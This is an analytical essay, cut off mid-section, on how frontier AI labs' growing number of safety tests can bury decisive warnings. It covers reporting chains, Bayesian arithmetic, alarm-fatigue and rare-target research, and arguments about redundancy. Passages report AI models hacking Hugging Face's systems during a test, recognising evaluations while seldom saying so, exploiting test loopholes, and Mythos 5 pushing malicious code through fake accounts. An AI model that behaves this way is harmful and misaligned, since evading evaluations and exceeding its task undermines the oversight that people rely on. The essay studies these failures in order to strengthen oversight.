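# Do more safety tests at AI labs make critical warnings easier to miss?

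## How a test result reaches the people who decide

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Before a lab uses a new model internally or sells access to it, its staff test whether the model could do serious harm, either in the hands of a malicious user or by acting on its own. They mostly follow rules the company wrote for itself. A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have one.

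Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development.

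### The gates

A gate is a test or review that a model must pass before the next step of training, use or release. The most familiar kind is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. In many of these evaluations, software gives the model a fixed list of tasks and scores the answers. Staff then compare the score with a level they chose in advance, which OpenAI calls an indicative threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar level, called an alert threshold. In red-teaming, people or machines make open-ended attempts to get the model to misbehave, and this produces transcripts and a judgment more often than a score.

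Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do some of this work too, on terms the labs set. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and they often share a single connection with a usage limit.

To learn what a model can do, OpenAI runs capability tests on a version that almost never refuses. In safeguard tests, staff try to get past the refusals, filters and account checks that limit what users can get the model to do. Labs also monitor the test runs with software that alerts staff when a model strays outside its task. This monitoring took on practical importance in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

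A model goes through many of these gates more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate checks for research, internal use and public release, and Google assesses various versions of a model before and after release. Each gate can produce flags, which are results or alerts that mark something for a person to look at. A flag is a false alarm if the danger it signals is absent. The predictive value of flags is the share that signal a real danger. If staff look into 50 flags and two signal a real danger, the predictive value is 4 percent.

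### One result, from the tester to the system card

Suppose that nine days before a new model's release, a tester at an AI lab runs it 200 times against practice servers built to resemble a well-defended company network. The model fails in all but three runs, in which it finds a previously unrecorded flaw, writes a working attack and takes over the server without help. Its success rate is 1.5 percent, below the lab's indicative threshold of 20 percent for this test, so the automated result is a pass. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent and real targets are about as hard to break into as the practice servers, 200 attempts give roughly a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

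The tester handles the result first and can shorten it to "1.5 percent, below threshold" or reclassify the three runs as a fault in the test environment, which is often the right explanation because test environments do break. The tester can also stop the finding by never opening the transcripts. If the monitoring software raised an alert during one of the runs, on-call security staff rate its severity and may close it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff investigated such an alert on June 27 and judged that the test need not stop.

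OpenAI's staff then compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any "noteworthy observations" that bear on how to read them, so whoever compiles the report decides what is noteworthy. That person's place in the company can change. In August 2026 OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. It replied that research leaders for each area report to the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), subject experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues comment on it. The company expects to analyse similar models together, so a result peculiar to one model stands out only if the drafters single it out. At the invented lab, the head of cybersecurity testing cuts the tester's two-page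 note to one line on page 41: "Three runs showed novel behaviour; follow-up recommended."

An internal safety group reads the report. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study. With three successes in 200, a reasonable member could argue for any of these, and the group is supposed to use holistic judgment. The finding affects what staff must do next. Once a Google model reaches a critical level, for example, staff must support its release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They don't have to write one if the group decides that the model falls short of that level. Google's staff can also adjust the alert threshold when they judge that a model is still far from dangerous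 despite reaching it.

The invented group asks for a deeper study. How cautious that is depends on the default action, meaning what happens if nobody decides in time. The finding changes the decision if the release waits for the study, but not if the release goes ahead on day nine with the study half done. Labs generally require a sign-off before a release, but it covers the model as a whole, so an executive can give it without anyone having resolved the finding on page 41.

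Escalation means passing a finding to someone with the authority to stop or change the work. At OpenAI, that person is the chief executive or a delegate, who may decide without the advisory group. The board can overrule the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide, then inform the board. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). These people can halt a release, or they can end the matter by accepting the remaining risk. If the recommendation they receive leaves out the three runs, they can accept that risk without knowing about it.

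The last step is the system card, or model card, which a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The executives have already decided by then, so the card can prompt outsiders to object but cannot inform the original decision. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic also redacts its public Risk Reports, but it discloses that each redaction exists and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. The invented lab's card contains the sentence "The model showed limited ability to find new flaws." Nobody lied along the way, and each person who shortened the result had an ordinary reason.

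### Decisive and merely alarming findings

A decisive finding is a result that, if true, should by itself change the decision to train, use or release a model. The change could be a delay, a stronger filter, a smaller group of users or a cancellation. A rough check is to imagine that every other result in the report is good and ask whether the release should still go ahead as planned. With the three server runs, it should not, at least until the lab has safeguards around that ability.

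The same model might also write, after a red-teamer has goaded it for an hour, that it hates its makers. Readers will remember this alarming transcript and journalists will quote it, but the release plan may rightly stand if the model behaves well in ordinary use and has no means of acting on the remark. The server runs are decisive for that plan, though they make rather dull reading.

The words "if true" separate how important a finding is from how certain it is. Three runs are weak evidence, but a finding that could decide the outcome is worth checking before the deadline. A reviewer who downgrades the finding from "severe" to "moderate" because it is uncertain hides the reason to check it.

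Decisive findings sometimes change what labs do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and so required stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

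Sometimes the decisive result is that testers could not rule out a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as over a threshold when staff could not show that the models were under it. Such findings depend heavily on judgment. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI that can do AI research, was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The more a result depends on judgment, the easier it is for someone later in the reporting chain to reclassify it in good faith.

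The definition leaves out cases where no single result is decisive. A lab may have good reason to hold back a model because of twenty middling results, and in that case adding them together is the right method.

### The claim, and two complaints that resemble it

The claim examined here is that adding safety tests makes a decisive result less likely to change a lab's decision. Call this chance *q*, measured once someone at the lab has the result. It is separate from *d*, the chance that at least one test produces the decisive result when the danger is real.

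Even if that is true, more testing could still make a lab safer, because the chance that a real danger changes the decision is *d* × *q*, and new gates usually raise *d*. In an invented example, a lab with *d* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.9 acts on 54 percent of real dangers. If it adds gates that raise *d* to 0.8, it acts on 64 percent when *q* falls to 0.8, but only 48 percent when *q* falls to 0.6. The new gates make this lab safer only if *q* stays above 0.675.

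It is also possible that *q* does not fall. A second, independent test that finds the same flaw makes the first result harder to dismiss, and a lab that adds reviewers and time as fast as it adds tests might see no drop in *q*. The claim that *q* falls therefore needs evidence about how people treat warnings when there are more of them.

A different complaint is that the tests are bad. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Axios quotes Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, on a "crisis in benchmarking" as many models score near the maximum. These faults lower *d*, and the remedy is better tests. The two problems overlap because bad tests can also produce false alarms, which may lower *q*.

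The other complaint is that labs ignore results they have understood. Imagine that the executives of the invented lab read and understand a full account of the three runs, but release the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch. A clearer report would not have changed the decision, but a board willing to overrule them, or a law, might have. From outside, this case looks much the same as a lost warning, since both end with a released model and a mild sentence deep in a system card. To tell them apart, an investigator needs records of who read what before the decision. OpenAI has committed to keeping some of these records, namely the reports that go to its advisory group and the group's reasoning.

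### Five ways to lose a warning

If *q* falls as labs add gates, the cause must lie in what happens to a finding between the tester and the executive. There are at least five possible causes, and they need different remedies.

1. People discount flags after many false alarms. Alarm fatigue is the name for slower, rarer or weaker responses to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. An on-call engineer who has closed forty alerts about broken test environments this month closes the forty-first, which was a real takeover.

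2. There is more to read than time to read it. Here the reviewers trust the flags but never get to the one that matters. Every new gate adds pages to the report, and the safety group still has one afternoon.

3. Staff pool or average the results. Three takeovers become 1.5 percent, then part of an overall cybersecurity score, then perhaps a single rating for a family of similar models. Each step is arithmetically correct.

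4. Each reviewer relies on the others. The safety group assumes that the tester read the transcripts, the tester assumes that the group will ask for them, and the executive counts both approvals as separate confirmations.

5. Somebody sees the finding and understands it but does not pass it up. Unlike executives who knowingly accept a risk, the people with authority never hear of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have channels through which staff can report breaches of the safety framework, but a disagreement about how to read three test runs is not obviously a breach. Fear can play a part too. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the company's oversight bodies that its dismissal of the three of them, all safety researchers, had left former colleagues afraid to speak. That is one side's account of a dispute.

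## What probability theory says about adding tests

None of these five problems would arise for a single reasoner who saw every result first-hand and never tired. Probability theory gives good reason to think that more tests could only help such a person. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to Frank Ramsey and to Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published hers in 1931.

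### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Good's argument has four steps for a lab that can run a test before deciding whether to release a model.

1. Without the test, the lab picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.
2. With the test, the lab sees the result, updates its probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected value given that result.
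3. Whatever the result, the action picked in step 2 is at least as good as the one from step 1, because the lab could still take the step 1 action.
4. Since this holds for every possible result, it also holds for the average over all results.

Let *f*(*a*, *r*) be the amount that action *a* adds to expected value through result *r*. The theorem is that Σᵣ maxₐ *f*(*a*, *r*) ≥ maxₐ Σᵣ *f*(*a*, *r*). The two sides are equal when one action is best after every result, so a test that could never change the decision adds no value but does no harm. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares this to tax policy. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state separately gets at least as much total income as it would under a single national regime.

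The proof relies on assumptions that often fail in an organisation, including that reading is free. Good counted looking at a record one already has as an observation, and recommended it "provided that the cost is negligible". By that definition, a lab that has run a test but not opened the transcripts still has to decide whether to observe. Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" means taking no time and giving up no other opportunities, as well as costing no money. At two minutes a page, a 300-page report takes ten hours to read.

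Good's reasoner also has unlimited attention and gives the fortieth result as much care as the first. The reasoner learns each exact result rather than a pooled summary. The theorem compares having some evidence with having none, so it does not guarantee that a reader who used to see one detailed result will do at least as well with a summary of forty.

The theorem also assumes that testing for a danger does not change the danger. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's formal conditions and credits Hirshleifer with showing, in 1971, that other people's reactions to new information can leave everyone worse off. If developers take more risks because they know a test exists, the test has changed the danger.

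Philosophers also dispute whether the theorem holds for someone who can't tell exactly what they have observed. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of 60 positions. A viewer can read the position only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer bets on "even" and loses. The viewer loses this way at every position, and so would do better not to look. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence works like this, but an organisation can lose the benefit of a test for much more ordinary reasons.

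### One useful gate among forty

A gate's detection rate is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe models that it flags. Its predictive value, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, depends on both rates and on how common dangerous models are. Bayes' rule gives this value as the probability that a model is both dangerous and flagged, divided by the probability that it is flagged.

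The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 2 percent of models are dangerous, and that one gate catches 90 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Among 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the gate flags 18 of these. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe ones. So 18 of the 67 flags are correct, which is a predictive value of about 27 percent.

Suppose that releasing a safe model gains 10 units, releasing a dangerous one loses 300, and holding a model back gains nothing. The lab should then hold back any model whose chance of being dangerous is above about 3.2 percent. With no tests, every model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, so the lab releases them all and gains an average of 3.8 units per model. With the gate, it holds back the 67 flagged models and gains an average of 8.7 units per model.

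The lab now adds 39 gates that cannot detect this danger, each with an independent 5 percent false-alarm rate. A safe model passes all 40 gates with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, so 87 percent of safe models raise at least one flag. Nearly all dangerous models do too. If the executives hear only that "something was flagged", the predictive value of that message is about 2.3 percent, barely above the 2 percent they started from and below the 3.2 percent at which they should hold a model back. They therefore release everything, and the average gain falls back to 3.8 units. The useful gate still flags 90 percent of dangerous models, so *d* is still 0.9, but *q* has fallen to zero. Counting the flags barely helps, since a model with exactly three flags has only a 2.9 percent chance of being dangerous.

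The harm in this example comes entirely from the summary, since the executives lose nothing if they can see which gate raised a flag. Each result from the other 39 gates is equally likely for a safe model and a dangerous one, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. A flag from the useful gate means a 27 percent chance that the model is dangerous, whether the other gates raised no flags or ten.

A lab with too many flags might instead make every gate harder to trip. To bring the false-alarm rate of the whole set down to 5 percent, it has to cut each gate's rate to about 0.13 percent, an adjustment called a Šidák correction. How many more dangerous models the gates then miss depends on how the test scores are spread. Under the equal-variance normal model, the scores of safe and dangerous models form two bell curves of the same width, and the gate flags any score above a cutoff. The original error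 rates put the centres of the curves 2.93 standard deviations apart. The correction moves the cutoff from 1.64 to 3.02 standard deviations above the centre of the safe curve. That is just past the centre of the dangerous curve, so the useful gate now catches only about 46 percent of dangerous models.

| What the executives learn | Dangerous models held back, of 20 | Safe models held back, of 980 | Average gain per model |
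|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Result of the one useful gate | 18 | 49 | 8.7 |
| Results of all 40 gates, by name | 18 | 49 | 8.7 |
| Whether any of 40 gates fired | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Whether any of 40 tightened gates fired | about 10 | 49 | 6.3 |

Tightening every gate is better than reporting a useless summary, but much worse than naming the gate. It also treats all 40 gates alike. If the lab knew which gate mattered, it could give that gate half of the 5 percent allowance and split the rest among the others. That gate would still catch about 83 percent of dangerous models.

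### When reviewers can examine only some of the flags

Naming the gate helps only if somebody reads the name. Suppose there are *m* flags, one of them decisive, and reviewers have time to examine *k*. If they pick at random, they have a *k*/*m* chance of reaching the decisive flag. With 20 reviews, that chance is 80 percent if there are 25 flags and 20 percent if there are 100.

In the 40-gate example, a dangerous model that trips the useful gate also sets off about two false alarms on average. A reviewer with time to check one flag, chosen at random, picks the right one about 44 percent of the time. Even if the reviewer always recognises the danger and the executives always act on it, the lab stops only 39 percent of dangerous models, compared with 90 percent when it had one gate. With 400 gates, the reviewer picks the right flag 5 percent of the time.

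Correctly ranking the flags by predictive value solves this problem completely. The useful gate's flag, at 27 percent, goes above all the others, at 2 percent, so the reviewer opens it first however many useless gates the lab adds. A real ranking will be imperfect. If one in ten false alarms ranks above the decisive flag, that flag is about eleventh out of 100, and a team that can review 20 flags reaches it. Out of 400 flags, it is about forty-first and the team doesn't reach it, whereas random order would give it a 5 percent chance of being reviewed. A decent ranking therefore lets a lab add many more gates before the team misses the decisive flag, but not an unlimited number.

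This model relies on the optimistic assumption that reviewers take the twentieth flag as seriously as the first, no matter how many of the earlier ones were false.

### Tests that share a blind spot

The 39 extra gates had nothing to do with the danger, but a second gate aimed at the same danger can be very valuable. If two gates with the original error rates make their mistakes independently and both flag a model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 27 percent after one flag to 87 percent after two. If the gates always make the same mistakes, it stays at 27 percent.

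The same applies to missed dangers. Two independent gates that each miss 10 percent of dangerous models will both miss only 1 percent. But suppose 8 of those 10 percentage points are models that recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Every test that judges a model by its behaviour then misses the same models. A second such test raises detection from 90 to about 92 percent, and a hundred more would leave it there. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Jones (2025) notes in the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that no number of backups can bring the total failure rate below the common-cause rate, and that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.

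Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked each of 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. Models don't always mention that they have noticed a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

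A model can recognise a test without acting differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats the two as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it knows someone is testing it, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. The 8 percent in the example is therefore only a guess, and the true figure could be much smaller.

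Even so, the possibility makes clean results hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

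Bad results are more reliable evidence than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

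Shared blind spots can also lower *q* if readers count each clean result as a separate confirmation. Suppose that three behavioural tests pass a model and a fourth test, which examines the model's internal activations, flags it. All four have the error rates of the useful gate. A reader who treats them as independent will put the chance of danger at 0.04 percent and release the model. But if the three behavioural tests always err together, the second and third passes add no evidence, and the chance is 3.7 percent. That is above the 3.2 percent line, so the lab should act on the flag and hold the model back.

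### Sagan's argument about redundancy

In these examples, the extra gates did harm only when somebody misread them. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra safeguards can also make a system less safe more directly. He wrote it when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks.

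His first concern was that a new component can disable the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his example of aircraft engines, in which 40 percent of engine failures also destroy every other engine, for example by starting a fire. If each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing on a flight, a plane crashes on 1 percent of flights with one engine, about 0.8 percent with two, and about 1.2 percent with three. The third engine raises the risk because it adds another possible source of fire but little extra backup, since the second already provides nearly all of it. Among nuclear guards, one who secretly works for the attackers poses a similar danger. A new AI test can weaken an old one by taking up the time of the only person able to interpret both.

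Sagan also argued that people do less when they believe others will make up for it. This can happen with guards and reviewers, who know about one another, but not with engines. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, but offers no evidence beyond the coincidence.

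Finally, safeguards can encourage people to take more risk. Sagan attributed the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* partly to this effect. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal. The cold had stiffened both seals. Other scholars blame pressure to launch, or rules that had come to treat warning signs as acceptable. A lab might similarly approve a riskier release because it has 40 gates, even though only one covers the relevant danger.

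How much these effects matter depends on their size, which Sagan assumed. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed that different assumptions give very different results. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. The force's overall chance peaks at 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's chance by 0.85 for each added guard. The overall chance then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it soon gets close to 100 percent and stays there.

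Bunn took the problem seriously, and added that a plant may overtire its existing guards with longer hours or give hurried hires less training. But having more guards also makes new safeguards possible, such as a rule that no one does a critical task alone. Bunn thought theory could not settle which curve was right, and proposed measuring it in exercises with mock attackers. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, common failures made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made the fall worse. Extra risk-taking did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common failure.

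Engineers usually reply to Sagan that the layers should be independent. Jones recommends components that use different technologies, come from different manufacturers, and share no power, controls or location. An AI lab could combine behavioural tests with study of the model's internals, monitoring of real use, and outside testers who report to someone other than the development team. If three such layers each miss one in ten dangers, and their misses are independent, all three together miss one in a thousand.

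The reply is strongest when each layer can act by itself. A filter that blocks a dangerous request doesn't need a reviewer's time, whereas three independent tests whose results all go to the same overworked safety group share that group as a point of failure. But a layer that acts by itself also acts on its false alarms. If each of the 40 gates could stop a release, the lab would hold back 87 percent of its safe models.

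## Experiments on false alarms, rare dangers and irrelevant facts

The calculations above assumed that reviewers take every flag they open equally seriously. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions for decades, mostly on students doing simple tasks. Volunteers often ignored alarms that had frequently been false, and overlooked things that rarely appeared. In some experiments, but not others, they also gave an important fact less weight when it was presented with unimportant ones.

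### Alarms that are often false

In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then warned them again to see how strongly they still reacted. He called the loss of credibility after a false alarm the false alarm effect. Breznitz also tried to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false, much as a lab's security staff might explain that a test environment had broken. According to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), public warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act.

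Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how far responses fall when some alarms are false. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of all alarms. The other 10 percent answered all of the alarms or none.

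Matching is a poor policy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true, a person who answers a random quarter of them catches only a quarter of the real dangers and makes the right choice 62.5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75 percent of the time, and answering every alarm would catch every danger. However serious each kind of mistake is, one of these two policies does at least as well as matching.

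If only 4 percent of flags were correct and staff at an AI lab matched their response rate to that figure, they would look into one flag in 25. That extrapolates well beyond the experiment, in which even the least reliable alarms were right 25 percent of the time. Lab staff can also read the details of a flag before deciding whether to pursue it. Still, the students' behaviour suggests that when alarms are often false, people respond less to the true ones too.

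Bliss and colleagues varied the share of alarms that were true rather than the number of tests producing them, so their result is a reason to worry about adding unreliable tests. Adding a test that is right more often than the existing ones might make staff more likely to respond.

An alarm's urgency makes some difference to how people respond. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, also used 138 students and the same three levels of reliability. It reported that the alarm's importance and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates modestly. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, which reduced the harm from earlier false alarms. A severity label might help in the same way, if staff don't give every warning the highest one.

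In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a separate system for faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made the students less willing to act on the aid's alarms and to trust it when it was silent, whereas misses seemed to affect only their trust in its silence. This does not mean that an AI lab should prefer missed dangers to false alarms, because a missed danger could do far more harm than a missed fault did in the experiment.

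These experiments support alarm fatigue as an explanation for missed warnings, though "fatigue" may be a misleading word. The students adjusted their responses to how reliable the alarms had been. A rested reviewer might do the same, in which case the remedy would be more reliable alarms.

### Targets that rarely appear

A decisive finding may also be hard to notice because nearly everything around it is harmless. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" start giving up on each image sooner.

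Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar experiment in which volunteers searched luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20 percent of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40 percent of the same weapons when 2 percent of the bags did.

Fleck and Mitroff published an early challenge, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, in 2007. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Each person saw 1,400 displays, in blocks where 50, 10 or 2 percent contained a tool. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

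Without that key, the miss rate rose from 10 percent in the 50 percent block to 31 percent in the 2 percent block. With it, the rate rose only from 4 to 10 percent, and the differences between blocks were not statistically significant. Before correcting their answers, participants with the key had missed 27 percent of the rarest tools, so in most of those cases they had noticed the tool but answered too fast. This suggests that an engineer who habitually closes alerts needs an easy way to reopen one.

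Each group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect that remained after corrections. Participants took less than three seconds per display on average. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. They therefore doubted that hasty answers explained missed tumours.

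Radiologists nevertheless missed more cancers when cancers were rare in a later experiment under ordinary working conditions. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's screening work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). They added the cases slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all the mammograms in the workflow were positive. The practice's 14 specialists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours and missed 12 percent.

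Seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in normal work were found by all six readers, so they were visible to specialists who expected to see cancer often. The readers also knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made the readers less careful, if anything. Prevalence plausibly explains the gap, but the design can't isolate its effect.

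The readers' false-positive rate was 20 percent in normal work and 27 percent in the later session. The difference was not statistically significant, but people often demand more evidence before they report a target when targets are rarer. If reviewers at an AI lab do this, the lab could set a written rule for how much evidence calls for a follow-up, so that the standard does not rise as harmless results accumulate.

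Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many weapons. They detected weapons better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) reports no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

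Researchers still disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10 or 50 percent of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the greater part of the low-prevalence effect. However, people reported their own lapses just after answering, and some may have reported one because they had noticed an error. If this explanation is right, a lab could help its reviewers with shorter sessions and more varied work.

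Giving people more time may not help much on its own. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

When a lab tests for many different dangers, each one may be very rare even if flags in general are common. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), by Mitroff and Biggs, draws on millions of searches in a phone game where players act as airport screeners. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players spotted these 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared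 more than 1 percent of the time. Players had little practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the gap. A reviewer could have the same difficulty with a type of model behaviour that nobody at the lab has seen.

After spotting one abnormality, a radiologist becomes less likely to find a second, an effect known as "satisfaction of search". In ten experiments with untrained people and non-medical images, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010, *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*) found that the strength of this effect depended on many factors, including how common each type of target was. In another experiment, 112 professional airport screeners examined X-ray images in which a simulated detection system had marked suspicious areas. They missed more knives when the system marked a harmless object and the knife was elsewhere in the image. An automated flag on a rude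 remark might similarly distract a reviewer from an attack later in the same transcript.

The rare-target experiments are the most relevant to the problem of having too much to read. If a reviewer who used to see one decisive result among 20 now sees one among 1,000, they may miss it even with enough time to open all 1,000. How often this would happen is unknown, because written test results are easier to search, sort and reread than the pictures of suitcases used in the experiments.

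### Facts that should make no difference

In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported that irrelevant information made people's predictions less extreme. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* illustrates it with a student named Tom. Tom's study habits are relevant to his grades, but people give them less weight when they also learn about his grandparents and his occasional games of pool.

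One explanation is that people average evidence when they should add it. Let *s*ᵢ be how worrying item *i* is and *w*ᵢ be its weight. An adding model takes the total, Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, and an averaging model divides that total by Σ *w*ᵢ. Suppose a safety report contains one finding that a reader rates 9 out of 10 for concern and three minor findings rated 2 each, each with a weight of 1. Including the minor findings raises concern from 9 to 15 under the adding model but lowers it from 9 to 3.75 under the averaging model.

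Adding is the correct way to combine independent pieces of evidence about a probability if one works with the logarithm of the odds. One experiment used two boxes of beads to test whether people combine evidence this way. Box A was 70 percent white and 30 percent red, and box B was the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each one back, and participants estimated the chance that the beads came from box A.

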